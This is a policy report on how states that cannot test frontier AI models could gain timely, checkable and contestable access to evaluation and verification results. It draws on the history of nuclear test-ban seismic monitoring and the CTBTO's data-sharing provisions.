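# How governments that cannot test frontier AI models could get evaluation and verification results they can use and trust

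## What is the problem, and which states have it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, the leading ones mostly in the United States and China, and a handful of government bodies test them. Nearly every other government has to act on what those companies and testers choose to report. It may be buying a model for its hospitals, supervising banks that want one, or working out how much to worry about a model that criminals could use. It has to rely on other people's results, which its own staff could not reproduce because testing requires permission as well as scarce skills and machines.

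Take a central bank. In June 2026 Rogério Zandamela, the governor of the Bank of Mozambique, called for regulation of AI in the country's financial system, as Whitehead reported in *Bank of Mozambique Governor Calls for Regulation of AI* (2026). Suppose that a commercial bank in Maputo now asks the governor's staff for permission to connect a newly released model to its payment systems. Before answering, they would want to know:

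- which version of the model the bank would get, and whether anyone outside the developer has tested that version;
- how often it makes mistakes on the bank's own work, in Portuguese, with Mozambican customers;
- whether its safeguards hold when a user sets out to get round them;
- what the same model could do for a criminal attacking the bank, which matters even if the bank never buys it;
- who could switch it off, and with how much warning.

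A trial inside the bank would answer much of the question about everyday mistakes. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026), an account of a Geneva roundtable that the research organization held with Kenya and The Gambia, argues for trials of this kind. Officials at the roundtable repeatedly asked versions of "What criteria should we use to judge the systems we procure?", and IDinsight advised evaluating the service rather than the technology in general. A health ministry can track consultation times, or how often clinicians override the tool, without asking a developer for anything. For a triage assistant or a farm-advice line, such measurements may be most of what a ministry needs.

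But a local trial measures ordinary use, so it is unlikely to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It also cannot cover a model that the ministry never bought. Central banks faced this problem in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic restricted it to the partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing, and about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* reported that Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from G20 economies and does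 not include Mozambique.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

Which models count as frontier AI changes as the technology improves, so a government that has learned to test one year's models has to keep learning. In its analysis of US policy, the Center for American Progress quotes a definition that covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

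An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, described the main kinds in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper from about its first year of work. Some tests are sets of questions that software marks. Others give the model tools and a long task to finish alone. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine.

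*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the kind of results that testing can produce. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which it must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

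Doing this work well takes more than an ordinary subscription. AISI wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers. It wants these because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal.

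The tester also needs skill at elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that a test shows its full ability. AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a motivated attacker might. A government reading somebody else's results cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester lacked skill.

Computing power is the easiest requirement to quantify. In the simulated network attack, AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each of ten attempts. That is up to a billion tokens for one exercise on one model, and performance was still improving at the per-attempt limit.

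The last requirement is harder to buy. Anyone designing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks must know how a real attacker would proceed, and AISI notes that this often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm. The tester must also protect the developer's secrets. AISI splits its staff into groups with separate access and gives each testing exercise a code name, precautions that few health ministries take.

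Even with all of this, a receiving government can expect at most evidence about a system's safety, not a certificate. AISI judged the science too immature for an outside evaluator to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

### Evaluating a model and verifying a promise

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule, or whether a statement it made is true. It is a check on someone's conduct, whereas evaluation is a study of a model. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), illustrates the difference. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Officials are doing evaluation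 when they work with a model during those days, and verification if they later check that the model the developer released is the same one it handed over.

The bank in Maputo would need the results of both. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month after Mythos Preview came out, AISI tested a newer version under the same name, which completed a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed. A supervisor holding AISI's April findings would therefore have to establish which version the supplier was running before the findings were of much use, and knowing the version would not help without a test of it.

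The same goes for agreements between governments. If several states agreed to hold back any model above some level of danger, each would need evaluation results to know whether a model was above that level, and verification to know whether its developer had held it back.

### Who counts as a non-frontier state

A non-frontier state is one whose government cannot test frontier models on its own authority because it lacks model access, staff or computing power. A state qualifies if it lacks either the capacity to test or control over its access to models. The definition includes control because nobody has settled who is entitled to test. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented, with developers setting them ad hoc for different parties.

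The United States has the capacity. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The US government's formal control is less clear, since the June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, but its control in practice is considerable. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first use of US export controls on an AI model itself. The Center for American Progress concludes that the American system is voluntary in name only, which seems right for the purpose of the definition. Not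 every American office can test what it likes, however. The Federal Reserve helped to summon bank chiefs to a warning about Mythos Preview in April and then went at least three months without access to it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

China is probably a frontier state too, though the case is less clear. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank critical of such powers, says the Chinese government can veto the AI products that its citizens use. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes Chinese models as near-frontier. Whether that is near enough is a matter of judgement, and China has no more authority than Germany over an unreleased American model. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone with enough computers run a model. A foreign government can test those models without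 permission if it has the capacity.

Britain is a hard case because it can test frontier models but depends on companies to share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and evaluators in other countries use AISI's testing software. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes the reversal.

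So Britain is a non-frontier state, even though it has some of the most experienced government testers anywhere. In September, AISI's staff could no longer count on having anything new to test, though they were as skilled as they had been in August. Someone could reasonably prefer to classify states by skill alone, but that would miss this change.

Germany, as an EU member state, is in the same category but has less testing experience. In April the president of its central bank, Joachim Nagel, argued that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos Preview (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported supervisors' worry that, without the model, European banks could not test which of their vulnerabilities it could identify. The EU's AI Act gives the European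 Commission the powers over general-purpose models, so the German government cannot order such a test by itself.

Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, co-moderated the Geneva roundtable, and the country can judge the AI services it buys. But it has no authority over the companies whose models those services run on. As IDinsight warns, a government can keep its citizens' data in the country and still depend entirely on models it cannot inspect. The Gambia, the roundtable's other host, does not even have an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so it has no obvious office to receive technical results. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with an institute or something like it.

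This broad category includes both Britain and The Gambia because both depend on someone else's consent. Britain mainly needs a supply of models that another government cannot cut off, while The Gambia would first need people who can interpret an evaluation result.

### What would count as meaningful access

Even a government that receives only a press release has some access to results, so this report uses a stricter working standard, "meaningful access". It requires that results arrive in time, include enough detail to check, suit the state's own staff, and are open to challenge. The standard has no legal force, but it is useful for identifying where a particular result falls short.

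Governments need evaluation results in time to act on them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A ministry that based its bank-security plans on the November estimate in the spring of 2026 would have been using a figure AISI had already revised. However, AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days and give low confidence, while its most thorough ones can take several weeks.

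*Enough detail to check.* Under the June order, US agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalized in August. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it rules out sharing them with foreign governments. If officials in Nairobi learned that a model had received the designation, they would know only that it had passed an undisclosed threshold on a classified test.

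Even detailed evaluation results can be hard for a state's own staff to use. AISI's April findings on Mythos Preview are detailed and candid about their limits, but a bank supervisor would still not know what to do with them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which are the kind a supervisor hopes its banks have. To turn "22 of 32 steps" into an instruction for those banks, the supervisor needs someone who understands what the simulation left out, and a central bank may not employ such a person.

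*Open to challenge.* The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for covered models and make the final decision under it, with no outside validation. Even if the benchmark were published, a developer or allied government that thought a designation was mistaken would still be appealing to the office that made it. Evaluations can also be too favorable. IDinsight argues that an independent evaluator who just repeats a vendor's claims is worse than none, because officials then trust those claims more than they should. A state that could not question the evaluator would be unlikely to discover the problem.

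### Why compare it with the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, would ban all nuclear explosions, and most of its members could never have monitored the world for them on their own. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects measurements from more than 300 monitoring facilities and offers every member state the raw data and the analysis, in what the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* calls a "reliable, equal and timely fashion". Each state decides for itself what a suspicious event was, and the organization provides software and training to states that lack the means to interpret the data. A state with no satellites and a few seismologists has the same right to the organization's data as a nuclear power. This equal access is the reason for comparing AI evaluation with the treaty, and the comparison does not assume that an AI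 model is like a bomb. But an underground explosion shakes instruments in other countries whether or not the testing state agrees, whereas a model on a company's servers gives off no comparable signal, so someone with access has to produce the data.

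## How did states without nuclear weapons gain a part in test-ban monitoring?

It took almost forty years for states without nuclear weapons to gain an equal right to monitoring data. In 1957, all practical experience of detecting a nuclear explosion deep underground came from one American test, and the agency that ran the test programme also decided what to tell the public about it.

The United States fired that test, Rainier, on 19 September 1957 in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. The radioactive products stayed underground, so distant observers could detect the test only from the shaking of the ground. The organizers had announced it in advance so that stations across the United States and Canada could try to record it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*. Their success mattered because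 few governments would accept a ban that others could break undetected by testing underground.

On 6 March 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, said that instruments had recorded the shock no farther than about 250 miles (400 km) away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), a newsletter from the end of that month, reports that the journalist I. F. Stone found newspaper accounts of recordings in Toronto and Rome, obtained a list of stations from the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, and asked the commission to explain. A Senate subcommittee also raised the error. On 10 March the commission corrected the distance to 2,320 miles (3,700 km), citing a station in Fairbanks, Alaska. One commissioner called the mistake inadvertent, but the chairman of a congressional committee recalled that officials had mentioned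 the Alaska recording in a closed hearing in January.

In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Richards and Zavales (1996) credit the correction to an outcry from scientists, although according to the newsletter the federation's own protest came ten days later. They also doubt the corrected figure. The Alaska seismogram contains many signals of about the same size within 24 hours, and roughly ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves comparable to Rainier's. An analyst could attribute one of those signals to Rainier only by matching it with arrivals at other stations. Stone could challenge the first figure because other people owned seismographs too, but nobody had the job of collecting and comparing their records.

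### Two blocs and one explosion

In July 1958 scientists met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each country belonged to one of the two Cold War alliances. The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier.

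The experts accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move downwards at some of them. But the Western experts pointed out that someone could reverse the recorded direction at most stations by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on a network in which the suspected country ran many of the stations.

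The conference settled on a compromise proposed by William Penney, the head of the British delegation. It called for 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. Penney expected the system to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage of those around one kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events of five kilotons or more that the system could not identify. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, this meant that two to eight times a month one side would have had grounds to suspect the other of cheating. The delegations did not agree on who could order an inspection.

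Within months the American estimate rose sharply. Drawing on data from new Nevada tests, US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it had become apparent that the number in those two countries was approximately zero.

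Several errors had made the estimate too pessimistic. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when the modern figure is about 7,500, and he thought the network could detect only larger events than it really could. He also apparently used the relation m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, which gives about 19 kilotons for magnitude 4.75. Later measurements put the yield at about 10 kilotons for a typical Nevada test and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, where the rock transmitted the shock better. A network able to identify events of magnitude 4.75 would therefore have identified much smaller Soviet tests than the Americans believed.

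Soviet delegates rejected the new data, partly because the seismographs were not the type that the 1958 conference had specified. Their better objection was that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions were calibrated to measure magnitude. A joint working group ended in late 1959 with separate American, British and Soviet statements. Soviet data met distrust too. In 1960 the Soviet Union reported that a large chemical explosion in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton test under Rainier's conditions would have. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without details to confirm it, but Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet comparison about right. Neither side had measurements from a neutral laboratory to consult.

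### The non-aligned states join the talks

Eight states that had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither alliance entered the negotiations in March 1962 as members of the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how they tried to break the deadlock.

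In April the eight proposed a monitoring system built on existing national stations. An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and report on suspicious events. A state under suspicion "could invite" the commission to visit. An earlier draft had stated the duty to accept inspections more clearly, but India's delegate, Arthur Lall, had insisted on making it vague. The Americans then read the text as making inspections compulsory, while the Soviets read it as making them voluntary. The eight declined to say which reading was right, partly because explaining the plan in detail could have undone the compromises they had made. Several delegates also feared taking on technical questions beyond their expertise.

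Sweden's delegation was better prepared than most and brought considerable technical knowledge. Its scientists doubted that inspectors would often find radioactive debris, and American scientists increasingly came to agree. Stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had recorded Gnome, a five-kiloton American test in New Mexico in December 1961, but the United States had announced its time, place and yield in advance. From the seismic signals alone, American scientists calculated a depth of 80 miles instead of 1,200 feet and would have taken the explosion for an earthquake. The foreign records were therefore good evidence that distant stations could detect such a test, but much weaker evidence that they could identify it as an explosion.

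The nuclear powers settled for a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them to continue underground. Meanwhile, the United States was supplying modern seismographs to 125 stations, most of them abroad, on the sole condition that the Coast and Geodetic Survey could have copies of the records. This gave many more countries good instruments, but only the Survey, a US government agency, was sure to have all the records.

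### Sweden's detection club

In 1966 Sweden proposed a "detection club" whose members would exchange seismic data directly and compare methods of detection. Its foreign ministry called a meeting of scientists in Stockholm for May to set up the club. *Swedish Disarmament Bid* (1966), a Reuters report in The Press, named Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy as the countries whose scientists would attend. Sweden also approached Poland and planned to invite Romania and the United Arab Republic. The United States insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, so Sweden hoped to find a detection system good enough to make inspections unnecessary.

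The CPSU CC Politburo (1966), the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, set out its terms in secret instructions to its Geneva representative on 26 April. The instructions said that the club deserved attention if it could lead to a ban on underground tests, but that its members should not be obliged to accept international inspection or monitoring on their territory. Members would provide seismic data "only on a good will basis", and each state, rather than an international body, would evaluate the data. *Extract from Decisions of the Politburo of the CPSU CC* (1966) records that Moscow decided to give Poland the same guidance and encourage it to attend.

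Voluntary exchange had a weakness, because a government could withhold the record that others most wanted, although stations in Scandinavia would still pick up a large Soviet test. The rule that each state judges the evidence for itself survived into the 1996 treaty. It suited a superpower that wanted no international verdict on its conduct, as well as a small state that wanted to form its own view and had people who could read a seismogram.

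### Stations of their own

The Nordic countries were already trying to acquire the instruments and the people. In August 1965 their foreign ministers agreed to explore a joint project, which the experts first envisaged as a single shared station. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic institute by insiders Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, recounts how separate national plans replaced that idea in 1967. Sweden planned its own station at Hagfors, and the United States offered to pay for a very large one in Norway.

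Both were arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area and linked to one centre. Analysts can add the traces with suitable time delays to strengthen a signal that crosses the whole array and cancel much of the background noise. The delays also indicate the direction the signal came from. The Norwegian array, which opened in 1970, had 22 clusters of instruments and was 110 km across.

Norway supplied land with geology well suited to recording Soviet explosions, and engineers and scientists to run the array. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, covered nearly all the costs. Over the first two years, the United States contributed 8.3 million kroner and Norway's research council contributed 0.22 million. The agreement allowed open sharing of the data, and the Norwegians put the data centre outside the fence of the neighbouring military laboratory to emphasize this openness.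 In 1971 the new institute, NORSAR, held a seminar whose speakers included Ivan Passechnik, who later served for ten years as the main Soviet spokesman in the international expert group.

The arrangement left Norway dependent on American money. In December 1970 ARPA sent the Norwegians a list of options for the period after mid-1972, including permanent closure. In 1976 it announced it would shrink the array. But by then the Norwegians had expertise that did not depend on the array's size. With American colleagues they designed a much smaller array, which became a model for stations in other countries.

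NORSAR's scientists also studied how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, the question that had caused so much trouble in 1959. Seismologists usually calculated an event's magnitude by averaging readings from the stations that detected it. For weak events this gave too high a figure, because the average left out stations where the signal was too faint to notice. In 1976 Frode Ringdal of NORSAR published a statistical method that took the non-detecting stations into account. According to the institute's history, which Ringdal co-wrote, this lowered the estimated number of events at around magnitude 4 by a factor of ten. Richards and Zavales also correct Romney's count downward, but by less.

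In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a joint assessment by seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. Ten years earlier, the official experts had been unable to sign a common text. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) summarizes the seismologists' findings. Seismic stations could easily detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world, and those of one to ten kilotons in most regions. Smaller explosions were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled the shock, for instance by firing the device in a large underground cavity. The seismologists thought that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor the world effectively.

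### The Group of Scientific Experts

Occasional meetings of experts continued in Geneva until July 1973. After the last one, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a government mandate. Sweden proposed this, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify a network of stations, the communication links between them, and centres to process the data, but it had no mandate to accuse anyone of testing.

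Experts from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, according to Console's list. These states included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, as well as India, Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and Mongolia. Six more countries, among them Norway and Australia, took part by invitation. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden was the first chairman, and Dahlman succeeded him in 1983. Ringdal was scientific secretary for all twenty years of the group's existence.

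The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short routine report on each signal a station detected, typically ten or more a day, with details such as arrival time, amplitude and frequency. In the first trials, in 1978, analysts read these values off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over the world's weather-reporting network. Level II consisted mainly of the full waveform, the recorded trace of the ground's movement, which took up many orders of magnitude more data. Stations would send it on request for events of particular interest.

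The division saved a lot of transmission capacity, but it also determined how much a recipient had to take on trust. A country that received only Level I data could compare reports from different stations and calculate where an event had happened, but it could not tell whether a station's analyst had misread the trace or left something out. If it also had the waveform, its own seismologists could reread the signal.

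The group's first global trial, in 1984, used Level I data to test whether stations could deliver their reports over the weather network and whether experimental centres could turn them into a list of events. The centres could not check whether the original readings were right because they did not have the traces. In August 1986 the Soviet Union submitted its own proposal for exchanging Level II data.

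The 1991 trial added waveforms, some sent by satellite, to the routine reports. The exchange reached 3.1 megabytes a day, far more than telex could carry. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the results.

For its third trial, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000, the group replaced the four centres with a single prototype in Arlington, Virginia. Console gives no reason for the change, but it may have been to avoid duplicated work. A centre has to decide which signals from different stations belong to the same event, the same problem that makes the Alaska record of Rainier doubtful. Four centres would have to do that work four times and then reconcile their lists. Having centres in both Washington and Moscow meant that neither superpower had to depend on the other's analysis, but this protection mattered less once countries could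 obtain the waveforms and check a centre's conclusions at home. The end of the Cold War presumably also made it easier for other countries to accept a centre on American soil.

The third trial showed that one centre could do this work continuously. More than 50 countries took part by running stations, supplying data or sending staff. The centre began with seismic data, later added underwater-sound, infrasound and radioactivity measurements, and eventually drew on more than 200 facilities. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, and two established earthquake agencies used them to improve their catalogues. The trial was still running when the treaty opened for signature in 1996, and by early 2002 the centre had transferred its software to the treaty organization in Vienna.

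### Where the influence came from

The eight non-aligned states gained a place in the 1962 talks because they were neutral, but neutrality gave them little power to settle a technical dispute. A state also didn't have to be neutral to play a part. Norway belonged to NATO and took American money, yet it supplied the expert group's secretary and hosted a workshop in 1985 for 84 participants from 41 countries.

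Sweden and Norway stood out because their own scientists worked on the seismic data for decades and their governments kept sending the same people to Geneva. Suitable territory also mattered, and Norway might never have had its array without it, but dozens of countries hosted American-supplied seismographs and few came to play a comparable role. Owning the instruments helped too, since nobody in Washington could close Sweden's station at Hagfors. Still, Norway's case suggests that a state could do without full ownership if it had open data and the skill to produce results that others wanted to use.

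Much of this evidence comes from Scandinavian scientists and their colleagues, who had reason to remember their own part as important. Although the non-nuclear states shaped how the world would monitor a ban, they could not make the nuclear powers accept one. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could already monitor underground tests by the late 1960s as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, but the nuclear powers went on testing for decades. Schmalberger's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991) observes that arguments about verification could hide a lack of political will. The expert group had worked for almost eighteen years before the conference began negotiating the treaty in 1994.

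Their influence was also uneven. Nigeria, Peru and Mongolia sent representatives to the early sessions, but the leading posts went to countries with established seismological institutes. The prototype centre in Arlington broadened participation somewhat through its visiting-scientist programme, which brought in people from many countries to help develop and run the system. Many of the analysts and engineers who trained there later supported the work in Vienna.

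## What does the test ban give every member, and who judges the data?

The treaty that opened for signature in 1996 made the experts' data exchange a legal right. Article IV, paragraph 4 of the text published by the CTBTO gives all member states an "equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial means, and an equal duty to accept verification by others. In practice this is mainly a right to evidence. Staff in Vienna record an event, work out where and when it happened, and describe it. Each government must then decide for itself whether it was a nuclear test.

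### What each state may ask for

Paragraph 14 of the same article requires the technical secretariat, the organization's permanent staff, to make all data, raw and processed, available to every member and to give "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores. On request, the secretariat must also share its methods, which members need to check its calculations.

The treaty's Protocol also gives members services from the International Data Centre (IDC), the part of the secretariat that processes the data. The IDC supplies its standard bulletins free and must review the data in more technical depth if any member asks. A member can also ask for expert help to "identify the source of specific events", have the IDC apply the member's own criteria to every bulletin, or install the member's own software on the IDC's computers. Members share the organization's costs on the United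 Nations scale, so a poor state pays little.

Members have equal rights to the shared data, but some can learn more than others by gathering their own. Paragraph 5 lets any member use national technical means, its own monitoring tools such as satellites and private seismic networks, as long as it respects international law. The member may cite its findings when it requests an inspection, but these paragraphs do not otherwise oblige it to share them. A country without satellites has the same permission as the United States, which is still improving its tools. On 30 September 2026, American officials set off an underground chemical explosion to get better at detecting small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

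The treaty also protects secrets. Paragraph 7 allows a state to protect sensitive sites and any information unrelated to the treaty. Paragraph 8 requires protection for whatever verification reveals about civil and military activities. Subject to that protection, paragraph 9 opens the organization's information to all members. Article II of the CTBTO's treaty text requires a government to keep confidential what it receives in confidence, and to use it only in connection with its treaty rights and duties. The treaty therefore gives members equal access to the data and places every recipient under the same obligation.

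Paragraph 12, on technology, is weaker. Members promise to promote the "fullest possible exchange" of monitoring technology, but each supplier can decide for itself what is possible.

### Which of these rights work today

The treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to the CTBTO (2026), 187 states have signed and 178 have ratified, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, lists the nine states. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

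Any state that has signed the treaty can open a secure account with the CTBTO and receive all the monitoring data and bulletins, even though the treaty is not yet in force. By February 2026 the monitoring network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Signatories also have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) interprets this duty as already ruling out testing.

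States cannot yet force another state to explain a suspicious event. Under the treaty, a state that received a formal request for an explanation would have 48 hours to reply, and the requesting state could ask for an on-site inspection if the reply did not satisfy it. Neither procedure is available until the treaty enters into force. Nothing yet compels a country to send in data from the stations on its territory either, so the right to receive data depends on other states' willingness to supply it. Funding is also uncertain, and SWP noted in August 2026 that the United States had not yet paid its contribution for the year.

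### From a tremor to a bulletin

To detect underground explosions, the treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data when the International Data Centre (IDC) requests it. It also provides for 11 stations that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that listen for infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactivity.

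The first station to record the tremor may well be an array. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) explains that an array's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of its sensors. Sixteen sensors could in theory detect a signal a quarter the size that a single instrument at the same place would need, though the real gain is smaller. The system time-stamps the data, signs them digitally so that recipients can tell if anyone has altered them, and delivers them to Vienna within seconds. Member states can get the same recording in what the CTBTO (2022) describes as near-real time, before any analyst has looked at it.

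At the IDC, software compares the average strength of the recording over a short window with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a set threshold, the software logs an arrival. That says nothing yet about what happened, because the arrival could come from an earthquake nearby or a larger one far away. Another program therefore searches for a place, a time and a magnitude that would explain arrivals at several stations at once. The results go out to member states in stages:

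| When | What states receive | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Near-real time | Raw recordings | No analysis |
| 1 hour after the event | First automatic list | Primary seismic and underwater-sound stations |
| 4 hours | Second automatic list | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound stations as well |
| 6 hours | Third automatic list | Any data that arrived later |
| Within 2 days | Reviewed Event Bulletin | Correction and additions by human analysts |
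| About 3 days after a station collects an air sample | Reviewed Radionuclide Report | Expert review of any radioactivity |

The analysts correct the computer's work and also add events to it. According to Kitov, about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin start as entries in the third automatic list. The analysts find the rest by other means, including searching the recordings from scratch.

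The data in the last row of the table can arrive much later than the rest. Seismic and sound waves help to show where an event happened and whether people may have caused it, but they cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gas can, but the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. A sample doesn't show where the material came from, so the IDC's analysts use weather data to trace the air back towards its possible origin.

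The IDC also screens the events in its bulletin. It applies standard criteria to each event, scores how well the event meets them, and sets aside those that look natural or fit a non-nuclear activity such as mining. The remaining events are those that could not be screened out, which may only mean that their signals were poor, so they are not a list of suspected tests.

A National Data Centre (NDC), usually a country's earthquake institute or radiation agency, receives the data. Its staff can accept the bulletin as it stands or redo the analysis from the raw recordings. The expert group faced the same choice in its trials, between short reports and full waveforms, but a state can now have both.

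Having both matters because the bulletin is incomplete. Kitov examined more than 5,000 events that the IDC listed between 2003 and 2025 in a region centred on north-western China. The way the numbers fall off suggests that the list begins to miss real events below about magnitude 4. Comparing new recordings with stored recordings of past events from the same place can reveal weaker ones, because events in the same place produce similar traces. In earlier experiments with this method, IDC analysts confirmed 50 to 70% more events than the bulletin contained, all of which met the centre's criteria for inclusion.

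### Why Vienna does not accuse anyone

The Protocol describes the IDC's products as "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and it leaves those judgements to the member states. This is partly because the centre may have only wave data for the first few days. Even firm evidence of a nuclear explosion would not always show who was responsible, for instance if it took place at sea.

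The political reasons for the rule have changed little since the Soviet instructions of 1966. No government has to accept a verdict from a rival or from an international official. The rule also protects the flow of data. States own and operate the monitoring stations, so a director who accused one of them of cheating would be accusing a supplier of data, and perhaps a large contributor to the budget. Seismologists elsewhere can also point out the IDC's mistakes without having to overturn an official finding.

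Once the treaty is in force, states would judge the data together as well as separately. An Executive Council of 51 members, ten of them from Africa, would consider any complaint of cheating and decide on inspection requests. The full conference of members could then recommend collective measures. A country with no seismologists would at least have a chance to vote in a body that had heard the evidence.

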